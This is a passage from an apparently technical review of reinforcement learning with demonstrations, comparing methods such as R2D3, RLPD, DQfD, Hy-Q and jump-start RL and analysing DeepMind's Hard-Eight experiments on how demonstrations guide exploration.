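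Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, built an agent called RLPD that, like R2D3, uses recorded data only to update its values. It has no imitation term and no training phase before it starts acting. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball for sparse rewards. RLPD was given only the 22 human demonstrations from a set of 500 recordings, but it still beat the best earlier method. When they removed layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the agent made no progress on any of the three tasks. Layer normalisation prevents the estimated value of any action, however unfamiliar, from exceeding the length of the weight vector in the network's last layer. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so whether demonstrations help at all can depend on how the agent's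 values extend to unfamiliar actions.

In the last step of the proposed route, the agent corrects inflated values through its own failures. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how badly learning can go without this correction. They trained agents in pairs. The active agent played a game and learned from its experience, while the passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose an action. The passive agents generally failed to learn properly from data that was good enough for their partners. The effect appeared across 57 Atari games, and with R2D2 as well as simpler agents. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair rated different actions best in more than three quarters of situations on average.

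Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the passive agent fails mainly because its network extrapolates wrongly to actions the data rarely contains, and that bad estimates spreading through the training targets make the problem worse. To test the effect of this spread, they trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, and it still failed in all but the easiest games. Expert demonstrations contain very few bad actions, so an agent trained on them alone would be especially prone to extrapolation errors.

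Theory gives the demonstrations and the agent's own experience separate jobs. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, analysed an algorithm called Hy-Q, which is plain Q-learning on a mixture of recorded and new data. In the version they analyse, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value and never a random one, so all its exploration comes from its estimates. Let e_t be the amount by which the estimate at step t exceeds what it should be, given the reward and the best estimate at the next step. If π is the agent's greedy policy, π_E is the expert's, and V is the expected return, then

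$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\pi}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t e_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t e_t\Big]$$

The left side is how far the agent falls short of the expert. On the right, the first term is large only if the value estimates are too high along the agent's own route, and the second adds to the gap only if they are too low along the expert's route, so an agent that does badly must still have at least one of these errors to correct. Training on demonstrations corrects estimates that are too low along the expert's route, while training on the agent's own failures corrects those that are too high along its own route. Song and colleagues prove that Hy-Q learns efficiently if the recordings cover a good policy and the environment and value estimates meet some technical conditions, though a large neural network may not meet them.

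They also tested a neural-network version of Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, with three sets of 100,000 recorded steps. One set came entirely from an expert policy, one was 20% random play, and one was half random. Cloning did reasonably well on the first two and failed completely on the third, where half the actions it learned to predict were random. A method that learned from the recorded rewards without acting in the game failed on all three. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for the game. Its advantage over the methods that relied only on recordings was largest when much of the data was poor, as one would expect if it uses reward to determine which recorded actions are worth repeating.

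### How much demonstration data to mix in

DeepMind found that R2D3 agents consistently did better when demonstrations made up a smaller share of each training batch. It tested four demo ratios on six tasks, leaving out the two tasks on which no agent had succeeded. It trained agents with five random seeds for each combination, making 120 agents in all. An agent counted as successful if it completed the task in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. The lowest ratio, 1/256, worked best on Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, while all four ratios did about equally well on Drawbridge and Wall Sensor.

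With five seeds, one lucky agent changes a task's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the result for any one task. The best ratio could be lower than 1/256, since DeepMind tested no ratio between that and zero.

At a ratio of 1/256, with 32 fragments per batch, a demonstration fragment appears once every eight batches on average, and about 88% of updates use none. R2D3 fills each place in the batch by a separate random draw because, with a fixed number of demonstration fragments in every batch, the smallest share above zero would be 1/32.

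*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* suggests that larger shares of demonstration data may cause overfitting, where the network learns details of the recorded episodes at the expense of what carries over to new ones. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. A hundred demonstrations of Baseball, averaging 492 frames each, yield about a thousand fragments. Over a million updates, the learner would draw each fragment about 125 times at a ratio of 1/256, and about 8,000 times at DQfD's ratio of 1/4. The agent's own data isn't reused to the same extent, because the actors keep supplying new rooms.

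DeepMind didn't test the overfitting explanation, and there is at least one other. The agent's own experience corrects inflated values, and each demonstration fragment in a batch takes the place of a fragment of that experience. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because at a ratio of 1/4 the agent's own experience still fills three quarters of each batch. Varying the number of demonstrations would help to separate the two explanations. If overfitting is the problem, the agent should tolerate a higher ratio when it has more demonstrations, whereas a shortage of corrections would depend mainly on the ratio itself. DeepMind lists the effect of the number of demonstrations on the best ratio as future work.

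It does report that no agent learned the Throw Across task from 100 demonstrations, when only 54% of the original demonstrations succeeded. With 30 more, agents solved the task on every seed. The extra demonstrations clearly helped, but that may be because they supplied more examples of success, so the result is only weak evidence about overfitting.

Other agents do best with far more recorded data. Ball and colleagues filled half of each batch with it and found this the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance, although the exact share made little difference. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six fixed shares between 0 and 0.5 on 24 simulated robot tasks.

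| Agent | Recorded data | Best share of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| R2D3 | 100 human demonstrations per task | 1/256 on four of six tasks, no clear winner on two |
| RLPD (Ball and colleagues) | From 22 demonstrations to large sets of mediocre play | 1/2, with little sensitivity |
| Agents pretrained on recordings (Yang and colleagues) | Large sets, from random to expert | 1/10 on average, but different from task to task |
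| DI-engine's version of R2D3 | Pong games played by a trained agent | 1/4, from one run at each setting |

These figures are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues' agents trained on the recordings before they began to act, and DI-engine's agent has the extra imitation term. RLPD limits runaway values with layer normalisation, which may let it use more recorded data safely. R2D3 faces a new room in every episode and has only 100 recordings, so overfitting should hurt it more than an agent whose surroundings hardly change.

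Yang and colleagues argue that no single share is best for every task, and their results support them. Each of the six shares scored best on at least one task, though some of this is chance, since there were only four runs per setting and the scores varied widely. Changing the share during training, in response to changes in the value estimates, gave an average score of 72.0, against 62.2 for the best fixed share. The step from none to a little sometimes mattered most. On three tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen, raising the share from zero to a tenth lifted the scores from 4.2, 0.4 and 10.0 to 38.2, 44.3 and 51.7.

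R2D3's demo ratio only sets how often the learner revisits the demonstrations, so an agent trained with a tiny ratio may still be copying the expert. In the ten-step chain, a demonstration that came up once in 256 draws would still eventually determine every action of the greedy agent, until exploration found something better.

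## Other training methods, from strong to weak pressure to copy

R2D3 is near the weak end of the range because nothing in its objective favours acting like the expert. Methods at the strong end penalise the agent throughout training for preferring its own actions to the expert's. The table lists methods from strong pressure to weak, but the order is rough because researchers can adjust most of these pressures with a weight.

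| Method | What the demonstrations do | Does the pressure to copy fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss (DQfD) | Push the value of the expert's action above all others | No |
| Cloning loss with a Q-filter | Pull the policy towards the expert's action | Yes, wherever the agent's own action has the higher estimated value |
| Reward for expert-like behaviour | Add reward for the expert's combinations of state and action | Not by design |
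| Reward for demonstrated states | Add reward for being in certain states | In some versions |
| Expert acts during training | Supply actions for the agent to learn from | Yes, the expert hands over |
| Starts from demonstrated states | Set where episodes begin | No copying term, and the starts move back to the beginning |
| Mixed data | Supply examples for the value estimates | No copying term |

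### Penalties for departing from the expert's actions

DQfD, which Hester and colleagues built in 2017, trains on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it starts to play. From then on it learns from a mixture of demonstrations and its own games. For each demonstrated step, it adds this loss to the usual Q-learning losses:

$$J_E(Q)=\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the margin ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the expert's action is valued at least 0.8 above every other action.

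A network trained on recordings can overestimate the value of actions the expert avoided, and the margin loss keeps those estimates down. When Hester and colleagues removed the loss, the agent started with much lower scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert and improved more slowly. Two simpler agents that kept recordings in a replay buffer but didn't use the loss also did worse than the full agent on both games. R2D3 later worked without the loss on different tasks, perhaps because its 256 actors generated so much experience that corrected the overestimates.

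The loss also keeps pushing the agent towards the expert's action after the agent has learned that another action is better. Suppose that in some demonstrated state the expert's action is worth 0.9 and another action is worth 1. If training minimises the squared error of each value plus the margin loss, the estimates settle at 1.35 for the expert's action and 0.55 for the other, so the agent keeps copying the expert. In this simplified case, it would switch only if the other action were worth at least 1 more than the expert's.

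Gaps of that size are easy to find in Atari games. DQfD replaces each reward r with log(1 + |r|), keeping its sign, so 100 points count as 4.6. This may be one reason the agent could still beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. In Road Runner, agents trained on reward usually find a way to score that looks nothing like human play. The human's best score was 20,200, yet DQfD stayed ahead of the reward-only agent for 36 million steps and matched it afterwards.

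DQfD keeps the weight on the margin loss fixed, but it varies how often it replays the demonstrations, because it samples steps with large value errors more often. On the hardest games, including Montezuma's Revenge, it replayed the demonstrations more as training went on.

Nair and colleagues designed a penalty that can switch itself off. Their agent has one network for the policy and another, the critic, that estimates action values. Its cloning loss is

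$$L_{BC}=\sum_{i}\big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The second factor, the Q-filter, equals 1 where the critic assigns a higher value to the expert's action than to the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. In the example with values of 0.9 and 1, the pressure to copy would stop once the critic had learned both values. Copying will end too early if the critic overestimates the value of the agent's own action, and continue too long if the critic underestimates it.

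The experiments with this method used 100 human demonstrations of a simulated arm stacking blocks. The first block starts in place, and the reward is sparse, given only when every block is in position.

| Blocks and reward | Cloning only | Cloning loss with Q-filter | Same, with some starts from demonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3, sparse | 1% | 99% | 89% |
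| 4, sparse | – | 1% | 54% |
| 4, reward per block | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5, reward per block | – | 49% | 50% |
| 6, reward per block | – | 4% | 32% |

With three blocks, the clone failed almost completely, although the combined agent reached 99% using the same demonstrations. The results for taller towers are less reliable because they come from two runs per method for four and five blocks and one run for six.

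The experiments also gave a reason to keep some pressure to copy. Without the cloning loss, but with the demonstrations still in the replay buffer, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never stacked four. It placed one extra block and then stopped, even with a reward for each block, because adding another risked knocking the tower over. The demonstrations contained the higher reward, but the agent had settled into a habit that earned a reasonable reward, and the cloning loss forced it to continue. The Q-filter helped with three blocks and gave mixed results on the longer tasks.

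Pshikhachev, Egorov and Ivanov (2022), in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, apply a similar filter using the rewards in the recordings. Their agent minimises

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\max\big(R-V(s),\,0\big)$$

where R is the return that followed the recorded action and V(s) is the return the agent expects from that state. If the demonstration earned 10 and the agent expects 4, the step has a weight of 6. Once the agent expects 10, the weight is zero. The same formula applies to the agent's own past successes, so these gradually replace the expert's.

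To test this, Pshikhachev and colleagues hid one good demonstration of a simple grid task among as many as 99 bad ones. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs could pick out the good one. They acknowledge that the filter can miss useful sub-behaviours. If the reward requires three stacked cubes, the basic method ignores a demonstration that stacks two and stops, because its return is zero.

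Researchers can also reduce the pressure to copy on a fixed schedule. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes DAPG as starting from a cloned policy and keeping a cloning term whose weight shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration. With a factor of 0.95, for example, the weight would fall to about 60% of its initial value after ten iterations and about 1% after ninety. Researchers who use this schedule assume that the expert is worth copying early on and that the agent catches up later.

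Sometimes the opposite schedule, with a cloning weight that rises during training, makes more sense. In *Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) consider demonstrations that begin partway through a task, with an object already in the robot's hand. The robot has to start with the object on a table, and no recording covers the grasp. Their method therefore keeps the cloning weight low while the robot searches for a way into the demonstrated states, and raises it as the robot reaches them more often.

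### Rewards for behaving like the expert

An agent can also receive extra reward for resembling the expert. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, maximise

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)$$

where J is the ordinary expected return, ρ is the occupancy measure and D_JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is a distance between distributions. The penalty covers actions as well as states. In practice, a discriminator like the one in GAIL estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state-action pair came from the agent and not the expert, and the reward becomes

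$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\log D(s,a)$$

If the discriminator assigns a state-action pair a 10% probability of being the agent's, the agent receives a bonus of 2.3λ for it. At 90%, the bonus is 0.1λ. GAIL trains on this kind of bonus alone, without the task reward r.

Most of the tests used a single mediocre demonstration and a sparse reward, given only occasionally. On Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to move forward, the demonstration scored 1,701 and the agent finished at 7,687. An agent trained on the full, frequent reward scored 6,717. On several of the tasks, GAIL settled at about the level of the demonstration, while training on the sparse reward alone usually made no progress. The simplest reading is that the agent found its first rewards by resembling the expert, then learned from those rewards to perform much better than the expert.

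Kang and colleagues intend the agent to mimic the expert early and explore for itself later, but their algorithm doesn't lower λ over time. The bonus probably matters less once the agent regularly receives the task's reward. Their proof of faster improvement assumes that the expert's actions are better than the agent's by some minimum amount, which is true only early in training.

They also argue that Q-learning on demonstrations is already a weak form of occupancy matching, which would make R2D3 harder to distinguish from imitation. They treat the target for a demonstrated step as the return the expert went on to receive, and derive a penalty of the form (ρ_E − ρ_π)²r². But a Q-learning target includes the expert's actual rewards for only a few steps, then uses the agent's estimate of the best available value, which can exceed anything the expert achieved. The penalty is also zero wherever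 r is zero, which in a sparse-reward task is almost everywhere. The argument applies better to an agent that fits the expert's full returns than to one like R2D3.

### Rewards for reaching demonstrated states

A bonus that depends only on states leaves the agent to find its own actions. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, reward a robot for getting close to any state in a demonstration:

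$$r_{\text{dense}}=r+\alpha^{k}r_e$$

Here k is the number of steps left in the demonstration from the nearest matching state, and α is below 1, so the bonus grows as the robot approaches the goal. The robot receives the bonus only if its distance from the matching state is less than the average distance between consecutive demonstrated states.

Pixel differences between camera images can misrepresent that distance. In a U-shaped maze, two pairs of positions were 0.5 and 2.0 apart, but their pixel distances were 4.10 and 4.18. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress each image in a way that helps predict the next one, and measure distance between the compressed versions. They also keep the bonus no larger than the penalty for each time step, so the robot can't increase its total reward by hovering near a demonstrated state.

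With five to ten demonstrations per task, a real robot arm learned to hover over a coloured patch, reach a block and open a drawer, each with 100% success. Training took between 26 minutes and two and a half hours. The block moved after each success, so a memorised path would not have been enough. But the experiment had no plain cloning baseline, so it is hard to say how much the robot gained from trial and error.

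This bonus never fades, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose a demonstrated route takes 20 steps and a shortcut takes 15, with a penalty of 1 for each step before success, r_e = 1 and α = 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the total penalties without the bonus are 19 for the demonstrated route and 14 for the shortcut. The bonus reduces the demonstrated route's net penalty to about 11.2, so the agent prefers the longer route.

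Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It gives every state a score Φ, for example an estimate of the state's value learned from demonstrations, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent gains the score of a high-scoring state when it enters and loses it when it leaves. If the score at the end of the episode is zero, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) uses this form and trains the scores of states away from the demonstrations towards zero, which discourages the agent from exploring there. This is close to pure guidance, since the demonstrations affect the search but don't change which policy is best.

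Another way to weaken the pressure to copy is to fade the bonus. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, give a bonus for states that a network identifies as expert-like, with a weight that can shrink as β₀e^(−λt). They say that such a bonus does not alter the best policies because it depends only on the state. The shortcut example shows that a bonus of this kind can alter them, so the claim holds only under the condition they attach to it, that the bonus decays to zero.

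Their demonstrations contained only every fifth state and no actions, so the agent had no actions to clone. With imperfect experts, the agent still did better than the expert on every task they report. For the HalfCheetah task, they deliberately chose a very poor expert, and the agent did no better than with the task's reward alone, though its results varied less from run to run.

### Letting the expert act first

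The expert's actions can also replace some of the learner's own during training. In *Exploration-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Demonstration Guidance for Robot Control* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2020), the agent looks up the nearest demonstrated state at each step. If that state is close enough to the current one, the agent performs the action recorded there, plus some noise. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The lookups stop once the agent's average score passes that of the demonstrations. The recorded actions are never training targets, because the agent learns from the rewards that follow them.

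In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two standard methods learned almost nothing because the reward comes only at the top. The "expert" was a one-line rule that pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving. They report improvements over ordinary training on several tasks, using 1,000 demonstrated steps for each, but ran each experiment only three times.

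*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* hands control to the learner in a more orderly way. A guide policy acts first in each episode, then the learner takes over. The guide's part shrinks from the whole task to nothing as performance improves. A second version picks the length of the guide's part at random for each episode. The guide can come from cloning, earlier reinforcement learning or a hand-written script, and it only needs to be reasonably good.

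Copying the guide's policy into the learner and continuing training from there often fails with value-based methods, because the copied policy comes with an untrained critic. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* shows performance falling as soon as the bad value estimates begin to drive the updates. Nair and colleagues had found the same problem when they cloned a block-stacking policy and then trained it on reward. The reward training destroyed the cloned skill in its first epoch, and the agent ended up no better than the clone.

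Resetting the simulator to a state from a demonstration puts the learner in that state without any guide. Salimans and Chen trained a Montezuma's Revenge agent this way, and it beat its human demonstrator without any imitation loss. But when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame, its score dropped from 74,500 to about 10,000. A clone would also score poorly under this kind of disturbance, so a poor score doesn't prove that an agent has been copying, as it may only have had too little practice away from one route.

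Their training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which ruled out repeat runs to check how reliable the method is. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Unlike resets, a guide policy works on a real robot, which nobody can reset to an arbitrary moment. Its variation also gives the learner a wider range of starting states than a single recording does.

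### Mixing in the data and nothing else

RLPD has no penalty, bonus or guide, so the agent is under no direct pressure to copy, and there is no such pressure to fade. Ball and colleagues found that adding recordings to a standard algorithm's training batches alone was not enough. Besides layer normalisation, RLPD uses a large set of value networks instead of one or two, and it can make many updates for each new step of experience.

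With these changes, RLPD scored up to 2.5 times as much as the best earlier methods, some of which trained on the recordings first or tied the policy to them. The recordings included a lot of mediocre play, which an agent under strong pressure to copy would have reproduced. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, adopted RLPD as its core algorithm because it can easily learn from prior data and keep improving with experience.

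### Why good states can be enough

A demonstration can give an agent useful starting points even if the agent ignores every action in it. In the blind cliff walk, where one wrong choice ends the episode, an agent that starts one step from the end needs only one correct choice to earn the reward. Once it has learned that choice, it can start two steps from the end, where it has only one new choice to learn. Salimans and Chen estimate about N steps of practice for each of N positions, or N² in total. Their measurements confirmed this quadratic growth. For 30 choices, the estimate is about 900 steps, compared with about a billion episodes of random play.

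*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* extends this argument to guides that don't follow the best route exactly. Let d_h^π(s) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h. The guide π_g has to satisfy

$$\sup_{s,h}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi_g}(s)}\le C$$

where π* is the best policy. In words, wherever the best policy goes, the guide must be there at the same step at least 1/C as often. Its actions do not appear in the condition. A guide that always carries the cup to the sink and then always drops it on the floor still covers the state in which the learner needs to practise.

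For a simplified version of the algorithm and a task with a limited number of states, the learner's shortfall from the best policy is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}}$$

with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T samples of experience. The experience needed to reach a given standard therefore grows with the fifth power of H. Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies it by 32 if the other quantities stay the same, while random trying with two options per step would need about a million times as much.

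The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of C. In the cliff walk, a guide can reach the last state only by making every earlier choice correctly. If it gets each choice right 90% of the time, it arrives at the last of 30 choices in about one episode in 21, so C is about 21, which is small enough for the theorem to be useful. If it chooses at random, C is over 500 million and grows exponentially with the number of choices, as the length of an unguided search does. State coverage therefore frees the learner from copying only in tasks where the guide can get some actions wrong and still reach the good states later.

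The same condition explains what resets do. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a jump start as replacing the task's usual starting states with easier ones. For methods that adjust a policy directly, how well this works depends on how the starting states used in training relate to the states the best policy visits from the real start. If training never starts near a crucial state, the learner has to find that state unaided.

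Plain data mixing needs a different kind of coverage, because nobody places the agent in the recorded states. Song and colleagues prove that their hybrid algorithm, Hy-Q, can compete with any policy that the recordings cover well, whether or not an expert ever followed it. They measure coverage with a "transfer coefficient", which compares the value errors along a policy's route with those on the recorded data. Suppose one expert does the first half of a task well and the second half badly, another does the reverse, and their paths cross in the middle. The recordings then cover a policy that joins the two good halves, whereas a clone of both experts would reproduce the bad halves too.

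The proof assumes that the value function can represent the quantities it has to learn, and that the environment has a low "bilinear rank", which roughly means that a small number of features captures how value errors differ between policies. The recordings must contain the right actions as well as the right states, though they can also contain many wrong actions, whereas a jump-start guide only has to reach the right states.

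The benefit is not guaranteed. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses an earlier proof that, in the worst case, no method can improve on both of two simple options: ignoring the policy that produced the recordings, or using it to collect all further data. The paper also shows that a combination beats both on some problems.

An experiment with a scaled-down version of Tetris shows more clearly how coverage can help. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) compares three sets of 300 trajectories: one from an adversarial policy, one from the learner's own exploration, and one with 200 from the adversarial policy and 100 from the learner. The learner did best with the mixture. Copying the adversarial policy could hardly have helped, so the gain must have come from the situations the trajectories covered.

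### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods fall towards the weak end of this range. Dong and colleagues use random variation shaped by imitation, *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* uses a temporary teacher, and Yang and colleagues use an adjustable share of recorded data.

Pure copying is still used, and it has improved. In one common technique, action chunking, a cloned policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. It therefore makes fewer predictions, which gives small errors fewer chances to affect later ones. Better clones can also provide better guidance for agents that go on to learn from reward.

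## Demonstrated sub-behaviours before any reward: the R2D3 experiments

R2D3 is not trained directly to copy the expert, and its agents receive a reward only at the end of a long task. If they reproduce parts of the expert's behaviour before receiving any reward themselves, the demonstrations have probably changed what they try. In 2019, DeepMind looked for this effect on the Hard-Eight suite, eight tasks it had built for R2D3.

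### Eight ways to reach an apple

Each task takes place in a simulated 3D world. The agent sees a first-person image of 96 by 72 pixels and senses whether it is holding something and how far away the object is. A large apple is somewhere out of reach. Collecting it ends the episode and, in all but one task, gives the only positive reward.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Average human reward | R2D3 with 100 demonstrations |
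|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock a ball off a high plinth with a bat, then touch the ball to a sensor | 7.8 | Learned, above human average |
| Drawbridge | Choose the most rewarding path across platforms, with one key on each to lower a bridge | 12.3 | Learned, above human average |
| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks and find a ramp | 7.9 | Learned, above human average |
| Wall Sensor | Touch an object to a sensor on the wall | 9.1 | Learned, above human average |
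| Push Blocks | Push the block that matches a sensor's colour into a recess | 9.1 | Learned |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two objects so that one stays against the sensor | 8.6 | Learned by one agent in five |
| Throw Across | Throw one object over a gap and carry another round it | 5.4 | Not learned |
| Remember Sensor | Note a sensor's colour, walk down a long hallway and bring back a matching block | 7.7 | Not learned |

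The layout changes in every episode. In Baseball, the agent starts in a new place, facing a new direction, the bat and the plinth are in new positions, and the walls, floor and objects have new colours and materials.

The three people who recorded the demonstrations didn't always succeed. In Throw Across, 54% of their attempts reached the apple and the average reward was 5.4, so the apple must be worth 10 points. At 10 points per apple, their average rewards imply success rates of about 78% in Baseball and 91% in Push Blocks. So in most of these tasks, beating the average human means reaching the apple more reliably than people did with a keyboard and mouse.

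### The scores

DeepMind trained five agents per task with each method that learns by acting, for at least 10 billion steps. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and beat the human average on four. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* lists the four in its main text as Baseball, Drawbridge, Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, and its table agrees. An appendix lists Wall Sensor Stack in place of Drawbridge. That list may refer to the best agent, since only one of the five succeeded on Wall Sensor Stack. If the other four scored nothing, the average score across the five could not have been much above 2.

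None of the three competing methods learned any task, and each lacks something that R2D3 has. R2D2 has no demonstrations, and DeepMind's version of DQfD is R2D3 without a memory. The cloned agent has the same network and recordings as R2D3, but it never acts during training or learns from reward. DeepMind also tried R2D2 with an added exploration technique, and a different agent, IMPALA, with an extra reward meant to help it explore. Neither learned any of the tasks DeepMind tried.

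DQfD failed even though it learned from both demonstrations and reward. Mixing demonstrations into the training batches was not enough for an agent that could not remember what it no longer saw.

The clone's failure is harder to interpret. DeepMind tried three learning rates, but 100 recordings is a small set for rooms that change every time. The clone also trained on the humans' failed attempts, and in Throw Across, nearly half of its training data came from them. A clone trained only on the successes, or with a newer cloning method, might have done better.

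### Pushing blocks before learning the colour rule

DeepMind compared the early behaviour of R2D3 and R2D2 in two tasks. In Push Blocks, it traced both agents' paths over 200 episodes at about 5 billion steps, well before R2D3 began learning quickly from reward, which happened only after about 20 billion. R2D2 moved around the room almost at random. R2D3 concentrated on one region and spent much more time in parts of the room that matter for the task, away from the walls.

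An agent's position is fairly weak evidence of what it is doing, since an agent merely crossing the room also leaves the walls. DeepMind therefore also measured how far the blocks moved. Over the first 12 billion steps, R2D3 agents pushed the blocks much more than R2D2 agents, which rarely moved them.

By 12 billion steps, R2D3 agents had some success at getting a block into the recess. DeepMind compared the share of blocks that matched the sensor's colour with the share expected from choosing at random, and concluded that the agents had not yet learned which block to use.

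"Before any reward" is too strong for Push Blocks. A wrong block in the recess makes the level impossible to finish, but an agent that pushes in blocks of any colour will sometimes pick the right one and open the door. Some agents may well have collected an occasional apple long before 20 billion steps. DeepMind claims only that the behaviour appeared well before R2D3 solved the task regularly.

DeepMind saw something similar when it returned to the Remember Sensor task. According to the web summary of *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, the researchers made each action last four frames instead of two, which shortened the episodes, and started each training fragment with a saved memory instead of a blank one. The agents then learned to fetch a block and bring it back to the hallway, but they chose the block at random and only occasionally solved the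 task. In both tasks, the agents learned the physical routine before the rule for choosing the object.

### Raising the bat

The Baseball task gives cleaner evidence. The agent must find the bat, pick it up, knock the ball off the plinth, pick up the ball, touch it to the sensor, walk through the door and collect the apple. DeepMind divided this sequence into milestones and counted how often each agent reached them. The agents had no access to the milestones and received no reward for reaching them.

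After 0.5 billion steps, DeepMind tested five R2D3 agents and five R2D2 agents for 200 episodes each. No agent received any reward in these episodes, though 200 episodes can't rule out a rare success elsewhere in training. The R2D3 agents still picked up the bat and raised it, while the R2D2 agents rarely touched it.

By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents were getting the apple in almost every episode. The other two were stuck at knocking the ball off the plinth, the hardest step to learn. The R2D2 agents were handling the bat even less than before, so longer training alone doesn't lead an agent to pick up objects.

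The three successful agents kept improving until they were more efficient than the humans. DeepMind explains that people found it awkward to rotate a held object with the controls, which made it tricky to get the bat into position. The agents didn't use a keyboard, and they refined the movement.

### A broken sensor and thirty more demonstrations

The agents' behaviour differed most from the demonstrations in Wall Sensor Stack, where R2D3 used the sensor bug to keep the door open without stacking the blocks. (The appendix places the bug in Wall Sensor but describes the stacking task.) After DeepMind fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks properly.

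This is close to an experiment that changes the reward but keeps the demonstrations the same. The agent used a trick when the trick opened the door, and stacked when only stacking worked. The evidence is limited, because only one of the original five agents began to succeed and DeepMind reports the follow-up in a single sentence. But it is the best evidence in these experiments that the reward determined which behaviour the agent kept.

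R2D3 learned Throw Across only after DeepMind added 30 demonstrations, which shows how much the agents still depended on them. The original 100 recordings included 54 successes, so the full 130 included at most 84. DeepMind had suspected that the task demanded too much memory, but R2D3 learned it from the extra recordings with no change to its memory, so a shortage of good examples seems the more likely cause of the earlier failure. The result doesn't help to distinguish guidance from copying, because either kind of learner should benefit from more successful examples.

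### From early behaviour to guided exploration

DeepMind concluded that R2D3 uses demonstrations to guide its own exploration. The argument needs four claims:

1. R2D3 agents perform demonstrated parts of a task before they regularly earn reward.
2. The demonstrations cause this behaviour.
3. The agents are trying out what the demonstrations make attractive, and are not trained to copy it.
4. Trying it leads them to the reward.

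The Baseball results are good evidence for the claim about early behaviour. DeepMind chose the milestones by hand, but picking up the bat is an obvious milestone for a task that requires a bat. The main limit is that DeepMind published this kind of analysis for only two of the six tasks that R2D3 learned.

The evidence that the demonstrations cause the behaviour is also strong. R2D2 is the same agent as R2D3 with the demo ratio set to zero, and the difference between the two was large.

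Part of that difference may have a less interesting explanation, though. Training on recordings that contain reward gives the network uneven value estimates, while an agent that has never encountered a reward has little basis for choosing one direction over another. Uneven estimates could make an agent cross the room instead of wandering near its starting point, so it would bump into more blocks. This might explain some of the block movement, but it explains Baseball poorly, because the agent there has to find a bat, grasp it and lift it. Demonstrations from an unrelated task would have been a useful control, but DeepMind compared R2D3 only with an agent that had no demonstrations.

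Even in Baseball, the learner had trained on plenty of reward by 0.5 billion steps, because about 78 of its 100 demonstrations ended with the demonstrator collecting the apple. At R2D3's discount factor, the apple's reward keeps more than a fifth of its value at the start of an average demonstration, 492 frames earlier. If R2D3 works by spreading value backwards through the demonstrations, the agents had already learned to value picking up the bat before they earned any reward themselves. The demonstrators' rewards may therefore have taught them this sub-behaviour.

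This fits guided exploration, but DeepMind did not test that explanation directly by training an agent on the same recordings with the rewards removed. That test would have shown whether the agents needed the rewards to start picking up the bat.

The claim that the agents are not copying has the weakest behavioural support. DeepMind compared R2D3's early behaviour only with R2D2's. It did not count how often the cloned agent picked up the bat. A clone might do so quite often, because cloning trains an agent to reproduce this kind of action and, when it fails, usually fails later in the task. The clone's score of zero in Baseball shows that it didn't finish the task, but not which milestones it reached.

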